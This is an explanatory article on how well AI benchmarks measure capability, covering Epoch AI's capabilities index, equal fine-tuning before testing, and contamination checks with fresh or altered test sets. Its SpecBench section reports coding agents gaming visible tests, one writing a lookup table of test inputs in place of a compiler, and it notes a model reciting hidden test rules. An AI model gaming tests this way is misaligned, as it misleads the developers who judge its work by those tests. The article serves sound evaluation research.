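This is an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, one far below it close to 0, and one far above it close to 100%. If a model has a capability of 140 and the slope is 0.1 per point, it should score 73% on a benchmark of difficulty 130 and 27% on one of difficulty 150. A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best reproduce the known scores.

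Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks to one another. If one group of models was tested on an easy benchmark and a medium one, and another group on the medium one and a hard one, the method can place all three benchmarks and both groups on the same scale. The units are arbitrary. According to *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a 2026 extension of the method, they are set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

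Epoch AI adjusts the scores before it fits the curves. On multiple-choice tests, it counts the score expected from random guessing as zero. It also corrects for known errors in a benchmark. For example, the first version of FrontierMath had faults in 43% of its main problems, so 57% counts as a perfect score and a raw 40% becomes about 70%. If a model has run under several settings, Epoch AI uses its highest score on each benchmark. It drops any model with fewer than four scores.

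The ECI's correlations with the benchmarks that Epoch AI compared range from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90. Some of this correlation is built in, because those benchmarks are among the ECI's inputs.

Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* concedes that a single number oversimplifies capability. The size of the gap between two scores also depends partly on the method. The forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. On this view, the index measures a tendency to score highly across benchmarks, which is related to capability but distinct from it.

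### "Claudiness"

Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis (PCA) on the data behind the index to see what a single number leaves out. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first component captured about half the variance. The large weights in this component were all positive, from 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4 to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, so a model scores higher on it by doing better at almost everything.

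In the second component, some weights were positive and others negative. The largest positive weights belonged to tests of agents that carry out long tasks on a computer:

| Benchmark | What the model does | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated firm | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a desktop computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a desktop computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
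| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting physical motion from pictures | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Answering questions about videos | −0.35 |

The analyst who ran the PCA described models with high values on the component as good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and perhaps mathematics. A colleague said of the component, "it's Claude". The five models with the highest values were all Anthropic's: two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The five with the lowest were all OpenAI's: GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini, two versions of GPT-4o and o4-mini.

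PCA makes the second component uncorrelated with the first, so the second describes a model's strengths and weaknesses relative to its general level. A model with a high value can therefore still be good at mathematics in absolute terms. GPT-5 is at the opposite end from Claude because, for a model of its general capability, it was stronger in mathematics and vision than in agentic work.

The component was only borderline significant in a parallel analysis, and the remaining components looked like noise. Epoch AI also had to fill many gaps in the table. It used models with at least eight scores and estimated each missing score from the five most similar models. This could make Claude models look more alike than they are, since the models most similar to a Claude model are often other Claude models. Still, the profile matches Anthropic's known work on agentic coding.

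### One ability or many

Ilić and Gignac ask whether their general factor is intelligence or achievement. In their view, intelligence requires success on new problems, whereas achievement can come from having learned the material. The psychologist Douglas Detterman raised this point in 2011, when IBM's Watson beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Watson's engineers had built it for that quiz, so Detterman proposed a fairer contest with new IQ tests. The engineers could add data and algorithms for the tests at the first level of the contest but not at the second.

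Language models come closer to the second level than Watson did, because developers are not supposed to train them on the benchmarks. But nobody can be sure how much of a benchmark is new to a model trained on much of the internet. Ilić and Gignac leave the question open and call their factor "artificial general ability". Models' scores on this factor correlated at 0.54 with their number of parameters, and most of the gain came below about 10 billion. The correlation doesn't settle the question, because a larger model might reason better or simply retain more of its training data.

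Epoch AI instead asks how many abilities there are. In what it calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, many separate abilities each take their own work to improve. Developers do all of that work at once because customers want models that can do many things.

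The two worlds are hard to tell apart because they can produce the same scores. Suppose three companies have budgets of 1, 2 and 3. In the deep world, each company spends its budget on the one ability, and every unit adds 20 points to its model's scores in mathematics, coding and vision. The three models score 20, 40 and 60 on every test. In the contingent world, each company divides its budget equally among three separate projects, and every unit of the total budget still adds 20 points to each score. The models again score 20, 40 and 60 on every test. In both worlds, every correlation is 1 and the first component accounts for all the variance.

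In general, both worlds lead to the same equation for the score of model *i* on benchmark *j*:

s_ij = λ_j f_i + u_ij

where λ is the benchmark's loading and u, as before, is the part specific to one benchmark. In the deep world f is the model's ability, and in the contingent world it is the developer's total effort. PCA and factor analysis estimate f equally well in either case. Psychologists have had a version of this argument since 1904, when Charles Spearman explained the correlations between mental tests by a single general intelligence. Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that they could also arise if each test drew on many small processes and any two tests had some of these in common.

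The two worlds would produce different scores when developers have different priorities. If the third company moved money from mathematics to coding, its mathematics score would fall behind in the contingent world but not in the deep one. Claudiness looks like a real example, since Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI counts this as weak evidence for the contingent world. A family profile could also have other causes, such as test software that happens to suit one company's models.

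Epoch AI gives more weight to developers' heavy investment in training data for particular industries, which would be odd if every improvement carried over to everything else. But training on that data might also generalise well. There are precedents for both patterns. AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go and could do nothing else, while early large language models learned from ordinary web text and beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

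Neither world requires gaming. A developer who works on mathematics and coding separately may get a model that is genuinely good at both. In the deep world, high scores on 20 familiar benchmarks are a good reason to expect a high score on a new kind of task, but in the contingent world this holds only if the developer has also worked on something like that task. Shared preparation for the tests themselves, such as practice with multiple-choice questions, would also raise f, and would look like ability in the deep world and like effort in the contingent one.

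More scores of the same kind cannot settle this, because they only reflect what developers chose to do. Researchers can intervene, for example by giving all models the same training before a test, or look for a task that no developer has prepared for. Epoch AI suggests checking whether an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual would still correlate with the general factor, but adds that outsiders cannot tell what is unusual for a model because they do not know what it saw in training.

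## Giving every model the same preparation before the test

Benchmarks may disagree because developers have prepared their models for different tests. If so, the benchmarks should agree more once every model has had the same preparation. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen tried this by fine-tuning each model (training it a little further on chosen examples) before testing it.

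### Training on the test task

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) use "training on the test task" to mean any practice that draws on knowledge of the evaluation tasks during training. This includes benchmark-targeted training and many milder practices. The developers of Qwen and MAP-Neo added instructions with model answers to pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from general text. The developers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their data to look more like question answering. Google and Meta chose the data for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by checking which mixtures did best on benchmarks. None of these practices requires the test items themselves, and the researchers don't regard them as malpractice.

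They compared 56 base models, which have had only pretraining, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. The tests were MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Newer models might do better just because their developers spent more on them, so the researchers estimated each model's compute, the number of calculations in its pretraining, and fitted the equation

A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

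Here A is accuracy, C is compute, c is the level of log compute below which models only guess, r is the accuracy of guessing and ε is noise. N is 1 for models from after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal compute. That lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data and tested them again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The lead shrank to almost nothing on both tests because older models gained a great deal while newer models gained little. Some older models that had scored no better than random guessing made double-digit gains. The GSM8K result is less precise. A related analysis put the remaining lead at zero with a standard error of 3.2 points, which is compatible with a real lead of up to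 about 6 points.

For MMLU, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues have good evidence against the objection that 600,000 problems could teach a model mathematics as well as get it used to the test. The evidence comes from an experiment that involved no extra training. MMLU normally lists four answers, and the model responds with a letter. In a "cloze" version, the evaluator instead checks which answer the model rates as the most likely continuation of the question. With cloze scoring, the newer models' lead on MMLU disappeared. HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions (unrelated to the ARC Prize puzzles), normally use cloze scoring, and newer models had no significant lead on either. When the researchers reworded them as multiple choice, a lead about as large as the one on MMLU appeared.

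The newer models were therefore better at multiple choice, but did not necessarily know more. Leaked answers are an unlikely explanation, since they would have helped before the change of format too. There was no such experiment for GSM8K, so it is harder to tell how much of the older models' gain in mathematics came from familiarity and how much from learning.

The researchers also created the lead artificially by fine-tuning copies of the older models, which then beat the originals by slightly more than the newer models had. Fine-tuning both groups again removed the difference.

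Newer models again led at equal compute on two contamination-resistant benchmarks: GPQA, whose owners restrict access to the questions, and MuSR, which was too new to have leaked into most training data. The lead disappeared after all the models were fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions. So a model can owe its lead on an uncontaminated test to practice with similar tasks.

On two harder benchmarks, the adjustment shrank the newer models' lead by only 19% (MMLU-Pro) and 33% (the hardest part of MATH). Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that their training data matched these tests poorly, since MMLU-Pro has ten answer options and most of their examples had four. When they cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the remaining lead fell from 2.4 points to 1.6 and was no longer significant. That supports their explanation, but the newer models may also have been somewhat better at hard questions.

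### The same training on 24 benchmarks

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) asked whether equal preparation would also make different benchmarks agree. They call their method "train-before-test" and ordinary testing "direct evaluation". They tested 61 models from six families, including base models and instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests. The 24 benchmarks covered language understanding, common sense, question answering, science, mathematics and medicine.

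For each benchmark, the researchers fine-tuned all 61 models on its training set, using up to 50,000 examples and five passes through the data. They tried three learning rates, which control how much a model changes at each step, kept the version that did best on a separate set of questions, and scored it on the test questions. They went back to the original models for each new benchmark, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models in all.

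To compare the rankings, they used Kendall's tau. This measure looks at every pair of models and asks whether two benchmarks put them in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

In the invented table of five models, mathematics and coding rank eight pairs of models in the same order and two in opposite orders, so τ is 0.6. Spearman's correlation for the same ranks was 0.7. τ is usually the lower of the two, so the results below are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's median of 0.73.

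| Measure | Direct evaluation | Train-before-test |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement between benchmarks (τ) | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Agreement of NQ-Open with the others (τ) | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Agreement between the two mathematics benchmarks (τ) | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Agreement of perplexity with benchmarks (τ) | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Variance on the first component, all models | 70% | 86% |
| Variance on the first component, Qwen models | 74% | 93% |

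Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.52 means that two benchmarks put 76% of model pairs in the same order, and a tau of 0.76 means 88%. Giving every model the same training therefore halved the disagreement, from 24% of pairs to 12%. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. NQ-Open, in which models write short factual answers, had been the clearest outlier, but after training it agreed with the other benchmarks about as well as most did.

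Training raised agreement between benchmarks of different skills even more than agreement between benchmarks of the same skill. Agreement among language-understanding benchmarks rose from 0.54 under direct evaluation to 0.75 after training, while their agreement with question-answering benchmarks rose from 0.37 to 0.76. By Campbell and Fiske's standard, the method greatly improved convergent validity but left these two kinds of benchmark with no discriminant validity. Consistent with this, a single principal component accounted for 86% of the variance after training, and models with more pretraining compute scored higher on it.

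Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower value is better. Zhang and colleagues measured it on Wikipedia articles, Stack Exchange questions and scientific abstracts from 2025. The models were all older than these texts, so none could have been trained on them. When the models were tested without fine-tuning, perplexity predicted their benchmark rankings only moderately well. When they were fine-tuned first, perplexity agreed with the benchmarks almost as closely as the benchmarks agreed with one another.

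### How much of the disagreement was unequal preparation

These results suggest that much of the disagreement between benchmarks comes from unequal preparation. In the score model s = a + h + u, a developer whose data happens to contain many quiz questions raises u on a quiz benchmark and gains little elsewhere. If practice has diminishing returns, enough of it brings every model to about the same level, and this part of u stops affecting the ranking. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues state this assumption and cite as evidence that the older models caught up.

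Models can be unequally prepared for a benchmark without anyone being dishonest. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up. Likewise, a model that does well on one benchmark and badly on a similar one may have had less practice with the second, which is a less serious accusation than gaming the first.

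However, equal training does not remove the advantage of a model that has memorised leaked test answers, because the other models receive only practice questions. A lead that remains after equal training may therefore reflect either ability or leakage.

Fine-tuning can also raise agreement between benchmarks when the models were equally prepared. The eight Pythia models differ in size, but their developers trained them on the same collection of text. Agreement between their rankings was still only 0.25 under direct evaluation, and rose to 0.88 after fine-tuning. It was probably low at first because none of the models had enough practice. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that every Pythia model did no better than chance on MMLU and GSM8K, and a ranking of models that all perform at chance is mostly noise. Correcting this shared lack of practice probably also explains some of the overall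 rise in agreement from 0.52 to 0.76.

The wide range of sizes adds to the agreement as well, as it did in Kearns's data. The largest of the 61 models has about 200 times as many parameters as the smallest. When Zhang and colleagues compared only models of similar size, agreement fell sharply:

| Parameters (billions) | Direct evaluation (τ) | Train-before-test (τ) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
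| 1 to 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 6 to 7 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 | 0.15 | 0.43 |

Fine-tuning increased agreement between benchmarks in every group, but much of the disagreement about similar models remained. Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, two benchmarks still disagreed about the order of 36% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. The researchers expected this because size is the main thing that separates the models, and it varies little within a group. The groups were also small, and some models may be so close in ability that no test could rank them reliably.

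### Whether fine-tuning creates the agreement

Fine-tuning might itself make the benchmarks agree. All 24 scores come from the same training procedure, and some models may respond to it better than others for reasons unrelated to ability. Those models would then do better on every benchmark.

Zhang and colleagues reply by comparing the perplexity of base models before any fine-tuning with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning. The two agreed at 0.78. Fine-tuning cannot have influenced a measurement taken before it, so they argue that the final ranking must largely reflect something that was already in the models.

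This is a good answer to the worry that fine-tuning imposes an arbitrary order. But larger base models tend to have both lower perplexity and higher benchmark scores, so size alone could produce much of the 0.78. Comparing models of the same size would be a stronger test. The argument also works only for base models. The figure for instruction-tuned models was 0.51. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to instruction tuning, which makes models worse at predicting ordinary text while raising their benchmark scores.

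A separate experiment partly supports the reply. The researchers repeated the direct evaluation with five worked examples in each prompt, which prepares a model slightly without changing it. Average agreement rose from 0.52 to 0.61, more than a third of the improvement from fine-tuning. Noise from short tests does not explain the rise either, since agreement on the ten benchmarks with more than 2,000 test questions went from 0.51 to 0.80.

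The choice of benchmarks may have made the method look slightly better than it is. Zhang and colleagues left out five benchmarks on which more than a fifth of the models did not improve with fine-tuning, and equal training might have failed to produce agreement on these. They also dropped a sixth because its direct-evaluation ranking ran opposite to nearly all the others, which they attributed to an unusual prompt. Dropping this one made the method look less effective, since including it would have lowered the starting figure for agreement.

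### Reasoning tests without a training set

Train-before-test needs training data, but many reasoning benchmarks have no official training set, and the choice of a substitute can greatly affect scores. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four public datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, varied by over 16% depending on the dataset. Giving every model the same examples does not guarantee a fair comparison if the result depends this heavily on which examples are used.

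Their alternative uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens those that earn a reward. The model first practises on a single problem with a known answer to learn the expected format. It then works through the benchmark's own questions without the official answers. It writes 32 answers to each question, and those that match the most common one earn the reward.

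Wang and Heckel checked whether training on the test questions caused overfitting. They trained models on half of MATH500, and the models scored nearly the same on that half as on the other. Across a range of models, their method raised the rank correlation between models' scores on GSM8K and MathQA, another mathematics benchmark, from 0.58 to 0.91.

They then applied the same reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to reasoning models that other groups had built from it. In the scores those groups had reported, the reasoning models beat the original by an average of 27 points. After the reinforcement learning, the gap nearly vanished. Raw scores can be misleading for other models too. A smaller model based on Llama scored 0.6% on MATH500, while a version with additional reasoning training scored 50.0%. After both had gone through the procedure, they scored 40.5% and 46.3%.

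Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning reflect familiarity with the task. Their evidence is suggestive but not as clean as the cloze experiment. The 27-point gap comes from the original papers, whose test set-ups may have differed from Wang and Heckel's. Several of the reasoning models also owed their gains to reinforcement learning on mathematics, so giving the original model similar training may have taught it the same skill. In that case the gains were real but easy to reproduce. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from the written solutions of a much stronger model, kept its lead throughout, so the procedure doesn't erase every difference.

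Unfamiliarity with a test can also hide a model's ability. On a benchmark that asks for a diagnosis from hospital records, preparation raised the accuracy of Gemma-3-1B from 21.9%, which is worse than random guessing, to 42.3%. The first stage of preparation was essential for this kind of test. When Wang and Heckel skipped it for another small model, the model learned to answer "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time, because the training favors answers that agree with each other, and a model can achieve that by always giving the same one.

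Writing code and acting as agents are two of the main uses of current models. Majority voting does not suit code, because two correct programs can look different, and the researchers have not yet tried the method on agents.

### Potential and performance as shipped

Direct evaluation measures how well a model performs as its developer released it, while train-before-test measures its potential, meaning how well it performs after a standard amount of practice. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* compares the choice between them to choosing between a worse student who prepared well for an exam and a better student who prepared less.

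The answer depends on how the model will be used. A hospital that plans to fine-tune a model on its own records should care about potential, and so should a developer deciding which half-finished model to keep training. Someone who uses a chatbot as it comes benefits from whatever preparation it has had, as long as it carries over to their own questions. *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree* (Zhang, 2026) divides the uses of train-before-test and direct evaluation in much the same way. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues recommended making train-before-test "a default component" of benchmarking, and the 2026 paper adds that it should not replace direct evaluation.

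An adjusted comparison can also hide progress that users would notice. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that newer models were no better than older ones at equal compute, but many of the newer ones were smaller and had been trained on more text. Llama 3 8B closely matched Llama 2 70B, which has almost nine times as many parameters and costs far more to run.

It is unclear how far the results extend to today's leading models. None of the 61 models had more than 14 billion parameters, and in 22 of the 24 benchmarks, the software only compared the probabilities the model assigned to a few fixed answers. It is also unclear whether equal training would make scores on long agentic tasks agree with scores on mathematics, and so remove something like Claudiness.

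The method also faces practical obstacles. Some companies make it hard for outsiders to fine-tune their models, which Zhang and colleagues consider a fault of the companies rather than the method. Fine-tuning also takes a lot of computing time. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues spent about 10,000 hours of it fine-tuning their 56 models and 400 testing them. Zhang and colleagues reply that fewer benchmarks are needed once the rankings agree.

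They also ask the makers of new benchmarks to publish training data. Developers could use this data to train models specifically for the benchmark, which owners of private tests try to prevent. That would do less harm under train-before-test, since every model gets the same training before the test anyway, but it would still distort the scores of any model that outsiders can only test as released.

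## Comparing familiar tests with fresh or altered ones

Equal fine-tuning does not remove the advantage of memorised answers, and outsiders often cannot fine-tune commercial models. A simpler check is to compare a model's scores on a familiar benchmark and on a new one that is as similar as possible. This only requires being able to ask the model questions. If part of the old score came from having seen the questions before, the new score should be lower.

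### The gap and its margin of error

Suppose a model solves a share p₁ of n₁ familiar items and a share p₂ of n₂ new ones. The gap is p₁ − p₂, and its standard error is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

The standard error is roughly the gap that luck in the choice of items would typically produce between two equally hard tests. If a model scores 80% on 1,319 familiar problems and 72% on 1,205 new ones, the gap is 8 points and the standard error is √(0.16/1,319 + 0.2016/1,205), or 1.7 points. The gap is about 4.7 standard errors, far more than luck would plausibly produce. With only 100 items in each test, the same 8 points would be 1.3 standard errors, and two equally hard tests would differ by at least that much almost a fifth of the time.

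An evaluator who tests many models should expect some gaps by chance. If 50 models had no real gap and their errors were independent, the largest measured gap would still average nearly 4 points at this standard error.

In the earlier score model, s = a + h + u, ability (a) and shared preparation (h) raise scores equally on the old test and on a good copy of it. The gap between the two scores therefore reflects only the difference in u, the part specific to one test, plus any difference in difficulty. It can reveal memorised items or tuning to the quirks of one set of questions, but not practice with a format. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues traced the newer models' lead on MMLU to practice with multiple choice, so that lead would mostly have survived a fresh set of multiple-choice questions.

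### New photographs for ImageNet

The method became well known through image recognition. For most of the 2010s, researchers compared image classifiers on the same test images from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Adaptive overfitting seemed likely after so many rounds of changing a model and checking its score. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, looked for it by building a new test set of 10,000 images. They followed the original procedure closely, taking photographs from Flickr and asking paid online workers which ones showed a given object.

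Accuracy on the new ImageNet images was 11 to 14 points lower than on the old ones. On a similar copy of CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, it was 3 to 15 points lower. But the classifiers' rankings barely changed, and each point of improvement on the old ImageNet test came with about 1.1 points on the new one. For CIFAR-10, the figure was about 1.7.

Adaptive overfitting predicts the opposite. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old test images, the highest-scoring models would have benefited most, and scores would have risen more slowly on new images than on old ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that the classifiers generalized poorly to them.

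*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the 11.7-point drop to how Recht and colleagues matched the new images to the old ones. They had tried to choose new images that workers recognised about as often as the old ones, but they had only a few workers' judgments for each image, so some of the chosen images were harder than those judgments suggested. Correcting for this left about 3.6 points unexplained.

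The ImageNet result is reassuring about repeated use of a test, but less so about leakage. Most of those classifiers learned from a fixed set of training images, while a language model learns from much of the internet, which may include the test itself.

### A fresh copy of GSM8K

Hugh Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) applied the method to language models in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They wrote GSM1k, a new counterpart to the school mathematics problem set GSM8K. GSM1k has 1,205 problems and the GSM8K test has 1,319, so the standard error in the worked example above is about right for GSM1k.

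Human writers based the new GSM1k problems on GSM8K examples, without help from language models. The researchers matched the two sets on the number of steps a solution takes. To check the match, they showed people four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k and asked which was the odd one out. People picked the GSM1k problem about 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. People also solved about as many problems from each set in a fixed time.

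The largest drops were about 13 points in the first version of the paper and 8 in the revised version. Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models dropped at almost every size, while the leading models of the time, from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, dropped little or not at all. This is only limited evidence that GSM1k is no harder than GSM8K, because a model that gets nearly everything right may lose few points even on a somewhat harder test. It would be better to compare each Phi or Mistral model with another model that had the same GSM8K score.

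The researchers also measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K problems, since a model tends to assign a high probability to text it has memorised. Models that assigned higher probabilities tended to have larger gaps, with a rank correlation of 0.6. This suggests that some of them had partly memorised GSM8K. But the correlation accounts for only 36% of the variation in the ranks, and the researchers doubted that leakage was the whole explanation. A developer could also produce a gap by training on close imitations of GSM8K or by using GSM8K scores to choose among versions of a model.

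Even the models with the largest drops could solve many problems they had never seen. A model that falls from 80% to 72% can still do arithmetic, although its first score was 8 percentage points too high.

A small gap between scores on an old test and a fresh copy also doesn't show that preparation contributed little to the old score. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues nearly eliminated a 19-point lead on GSM8K by giving models equal practice. That lead was more than twice the largest drop on GSM1k. The studies measured different things on different models, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they fit the idea that most of the benefit of practice carries over to a fresh copy and so leaves no gap.

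### Altered coding tasks

Coding agents now work on tasks far longer than a school mathematics problem, and writing a matched copy of such a task takes much more work. Altering an existing task is easier. An agent that has memorised the old solution, or learned the habits that the old tests reward, may then fail the altered version.

Gavin Lo and Justin Lo (2026) did this in *MaxxBench*, using tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark from the company Datacurve. DeepSWE has 113 long software tasks based on 91 open-source projects. According to Epoch AI, its makers wrote the tasks from scratch and never contributed the solutions to the projects, which limits contamination. They also wrote the grading programs by hand to check what the software does rather than look for one particular solution. Lo and Lo changed the requirements or the starting code of 89 tasks and updated the reference solutions and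 tests to match. One change, for example, required lowercase filenames.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* includes a replication with two Chinese models, which the researchers ran on the original and altered versions of the same 89 tasks:

| Tasks solved | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original version | 75.8% | 83.8% |
| Altered version | 62.5% | 68.0% |
| Drop (points) | 13.3 | 15.8 |

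The margin of error is large and somewhat hard to estimate. The researchers ran each original task four times and each altered task twice, for up to 356 original and 178 altered attempts per model. If all these attempts were independent, the standard error of each drop would be about 4 points. But attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Counting each task only once gives a standard error of 6 to 7 points, which is probably too high because each altered task is paired with its original, and pairing usually makes a comparison more precise.

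The standard error is about 5 points, so the drops are 2.7 and 3.2 standard errors. Both are unlikely to be luck, but either true drop could easily be 10 points larger or smaller than measured. The 2.5-point difference between the two models is well within the error, so the replication does not show that Kimi depended more on the familiar tasks than DeepSeek did.

The cause of the drops is less clear. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* interprets them as a sign that leading models may overfit to specific benchmarks, and memory is a plausible explanation for Kimi, which has stated hidden test rules from a different benchmark in its reasoning. But the altered tasks may also just be harder, since an extra requirement adds another way to fail and the new starting code may be less conventional. An agent could ignore the instruction about lowercase filenames because it is repeating an old solution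 or because it is careless, and it would fail the task either way.

Other models' results should help separate these explanations. Lo and Lo found that many agents' scores dropped sharply. If nearly every agent loses a similar amount, the simplest explanation is that the changed tasks are harder, though many developers may also have trained on similar material. An agent that kept its score would be more informative, because it would show that the changes don't necessarily make the tasks harder for a capable model.

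Researchers could also measure the effect of the alterations directly by writing entirely new tasks, altering them in the same ways, and testing models on both versions before publishing either. No model could have memorised the originals, so any drop in scores would come from the alterations. Subtracting that drop from the one on DeepSWE would give a much better estimate of how much familiarity had raised scores.

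### Visible and held-out tests within one task

A coding agent can also overfit to tests it first sees during a task. Agents can usually run a set of tests without limit, and a developer who cannot read all the code an agent writes has little else to judge it by. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how far these visible tests can mislead. It gave agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a parser for the JSON data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference solution) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000 lines).

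Each job came with a written specification and an average of 59 visible tests. When the agent finished, the researchers ran its program on an average of 93 held-out tests, which the agent had not seen. They subtracted the held-out pass rate from the visible one and called the result the reward hacking gap. Reward hacking is the usual term for scoring well on a measure without achieving what the measure is for.

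The visible tests check features one at a time, while the held-out tests combine them. For a database, separate visible tests cover the commands that select, join and group data, and a held-out test might use all three in one query. Zhao and colleagues argue this is fair because the specification requires the features to work together and the reference program passes every test.

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their held-out scores varied widely. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a gap of 43 to 48 points between the two with each of the three search strategies tested. Longer programs gave worse results. When the reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines, the worst gap was 21 points. Above 25,000 lines, it reached 100 points, meaning that a program passed every visible test and no held-out one. The 90th percentile of the gap, the level that only the worst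 tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size. However, code size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

Some of this was clearly gaming. One agent was supposed to build a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, but instead wrote a 2,900-line lookup table of the test inputs.

Ordinary bad engineering probably accounts for much of the rest of the gap. Features that work separately often fail together, especially in a large program, and weaker programmers make more of these mistakes. This would explain why the gap grew with the size of the program and why models with lower MMLU scores had larger gaps. Zhao and colleagues are right that a correct program would pass both sets of tests, but an agent that only tried to follow the specification can still fail the second set because it wasn't good enough at programming.

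A third set of tests would help to distinguish a lookup table from a genuine program whose features work separately but not together. These tests would be hidden, like the held-out tests, but would check one feature at a time, like the visible ones. The lookup table would fail them because it only contains answers for the visible tests, whereas the genuine program would pass.

SpecBench also offers a small-scale test of adaptive overfitting, since its agents revise their programs repeatedly and check the visible score each time. More revision did not reliably close the gap, and the largest gaps often grew. OpenAI's agent Codex had its largest gap with Autoresearch, a search strategy that always keeps the version with the best visible score. This would be expected if selection favoured programs that fitted the visible tests. But OpenCode, an open-source agent, had its largest gap with AIDE,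 a strategy that explores several branches. So how much selection widens the gap seems to depend on the agent and on whether the search happens to find a better design.

### Separating difficulty from exposure

The main weakness of all these comparisons is that a copy is never exactly as hard as its original. Recht and colleagues chose their images with great care, but Engstrom and colleagues estimate that a difference in difficulty still changed accuracy by about 8 points, as much as the largest drop on GSM1k.

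When a new test is meant to be harder, a drop in scores is even less informative. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) collects the scores that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had reported on 52 benchmarks. Models often did consistently well on the existing benchmarks of a skill, then scored lower on a new, harder one. Deveci and Ataman point out that the lower scores could be due to the new benchmark's difficulty or to contamination of the old ones.

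The usual remedy is to compare how much several models' scores drop. If the new test is harder, every model should score lower, and one that drops much more than the others probably got more of its old score from familiarity with the original test. The ImageNet classifiers all dropped and kept their ranking, which suggested that the new test was harder. Only some model families dropped on GSM1k, a sign that those families had been exposed to the original test.

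Comparing drops in percentage points can be misleading, though, because the same increase in difficulty costs some models more points than others. Suppose a new test halves every model's odds of solving an item. (If a model solves 80% of items, its odds are 4 to 1, and half of that is 2 to 1, or 67%.) The drops would then look like this:

| Score on the old test | Score on the harder test | Drop (points) |
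|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 5 |
| 80% | 67% | 13 |
| 50% | 33% | 17 |
| 20% | 11% | 9 |

None of the scores in this table reflect gaming, yet one model loses more than three times as many points as another. Comparing changes in the odds removes this distortion, at least if scores follow the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses for its capabilities index and the two tests have the same slope.

The two models in the MaxxBench replication illustrate this. DeepSeek's odds of success fell by a factor of 1.9, from about 3.1:1 on the original tasks to 1.7:1 on the altered ones. If Kimi's odds had fallen by the same factor, its score would have dropped from 83.8% to about 73%. It dropped to 68%, about 5 points further. A difference like this would point to greater exposure, but with so few tasks it is less than one standard error.

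The comparison also depends on the choice of reference models. If every developer has trained on the same leaked tasks, every model's score will drop on the new test, and the test will just look harder. Models released before the original benchmark are a safer reference because they cannot have trained on it, but they may be too weak to solve many of the tasks in either version.

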